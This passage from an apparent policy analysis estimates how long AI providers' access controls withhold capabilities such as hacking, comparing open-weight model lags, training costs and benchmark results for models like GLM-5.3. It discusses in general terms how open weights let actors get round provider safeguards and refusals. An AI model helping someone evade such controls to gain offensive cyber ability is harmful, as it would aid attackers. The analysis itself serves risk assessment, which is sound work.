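GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, though. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular. It was Irregular's best recorded result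 for an open model, but still behind the leading models.

The controls on Mythos Preview kept a restricted ability from the public for about four months, and kept that ability at full strength from the public for longer. AISI's tests suggest that such delays may be getting shorter. In hacking, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 7 months for those AISI tested in 2026.

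### Why public benchmarks understate the gap

Leaked questions and practice for well-known tests can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Around mid-2026, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions.

GLM-5.3 shows how misleading a single public test can be. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On that test alone, open models would seem to have no lag at all. (Fable 5's safeguards restrict its use in cybersecurity, which may have lowered its score.)

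Open models also tend to lag further behind on unfamiliar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind on a benchmark that tests visual and spatial reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Interconnects reports that they were also far behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. It adds that open models handle long inputs less well and that users have to restart them more often.

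CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in overall ability when it came out in June 2026. In hacking it was four months behind, so the lag isn't always longer for dangerous skills.

Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Testers who run an open model through an outside hosting company may also get a faulty version.

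A lag of six to ten months seems a better estimate than four for difficult work that developers haven't trained models for. That is still shorter than the time a group with $5 million would need to afford and train its own model, even if the compute needed falls 60-fold a year.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Delay after the frontier | Main expense | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on $5 million | 1.1 to 3.4 years, plus months of training | Computing and wages | Secret methods, controls on chips |
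| Run a leading open-weight model | About 4 months on public tests, 6 to 10 on harder ones | Renting chips | An end to releases |
| Adapt a leading open-weight model | The same, plus weeks or months of work | Wages | An end to releases, gaps in what the model knows |
| Run a small model on a gaming chip | 6 to 12 months in 2025, perhaps longer now | One chip | An end to releases |

The same formula gives the budget a group would need to train the model before somebody releases an open one. To afford a $140 million run within four months, the group would need $88 million for the final run if g is 3, or $32 million if g is 60. The full cost would be roughly $265 million or $100 million, respectively. Only the richest small group could pay even the lower figure, and an open model would probably appear while that group was still training its own.

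The faster rates of progress help the group less than they seem to, because several of the record-setting models behind those rates had open weights. By the time the group could afford to train a model that matched one of them, it could also download the original.

A small group could afford to reproduce some leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that several released between May 2025 and January 2026 took about 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At $2.74 per H100-hour, that much computing costs $8 million to $11 million, or about $28 million to $38 million with failed runs, experiments and a year's wages for 15 engineers included. But the group would end up with a model much like one it could have downloaded for free.

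As long as strong open-weight models keep appearing, a group rarely has a reason to train a model from scratch. For most capabilities, a provider's access controls stop mattering when a suitable open model is released.

### If releases stop or leave out the dangerous ability

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the hacking risk, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to Baptista and Chen, the company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The two-week delay is also a small part of a lag of several months.

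Governments had not stopped the releases either. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House framework that covered reviews of closed models for hacking risks but reportedly didn't cover open ones. Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on December 1.

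If developers stopped releasing open models, a group would depend on its own training for any newer capability, but it could still start from the best model already released. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 cost about 5% as much as training V3, the model it was built on. If adding a new $140 million capability to an existing open model took only 5% of that cost, the group with $5 million and five engineers would wait between five months and 1.3 years, rather than 1.1 to 3.4 years. The percentage would rise as the last open model fell further behind the frontier, until starting from it saved little.

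A developer can also leave hazardous biology out of a model's training data before releasing it, so the group would have to add that knowledge with its own data and expertise. Controls on biological capabilities may therefore last longer than controls on hacking, which tends to come with general programming ability. AISI warns against applying its estimate of the lag in hacking to other fields.

### How the effect fades

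Access controls stop working at different times for different actors. The table shows how long each would wait for a capability that costs $140 million to train, counting only the final training run and assuming nobody releases a model with that capability.

| Budget for the final run | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
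| $5 million | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| $1 million | 3.5 years | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| $1,000 | 8.5 years | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |

Having a tenth of the money adds between six months and 1.6 years. Skill makes a similar difference, because an inexperienced team wastes more compute and needs more attempts. The controls therefore lose their effect on rich and capable groups first, and on hobbyists years later. (The last row is probably too low, since some of the best methods save little compute in very small runs.)

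An open-weight release removes most of these differences at once, but users still need the hardware to run the model. The largest open models are about a terabyte and need around 16 H100s, which together rent for about $44 an hour. For anyone who can manage that, the work itself is cheap. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models solved every time cost an average of $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6.

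Patience and skill then matter more than money. Someone using a weaker model has to notice its mistakes, correct them and try again. GLM-5.3, for example, failed at most of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. A stronger closed model would need less help, so it would be most useful to people who can't give any. A provider's controls are also most likely to stop these people, since they may not know how to get around a refusal or set up their own model.

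Once some groups can afford to train a capability themselves, the value of still stopping everyone else depends on the kind of harm. Suppose ten groups with $5 million each and 10,000 people with $1,000 each all want the same unreleased capability. If g is 6, the cost of the final training run falls from $140 million to about $2.1 million in two years. All ten groups can then afford it, while the controls still stop the 10,000 people. Stopping them would prevent a great deal of harm if the capability were breaking into small businesses, because the damage grows with the number of attackers. It would prevent much less if the capability were making a pathogen that one group could release alone.
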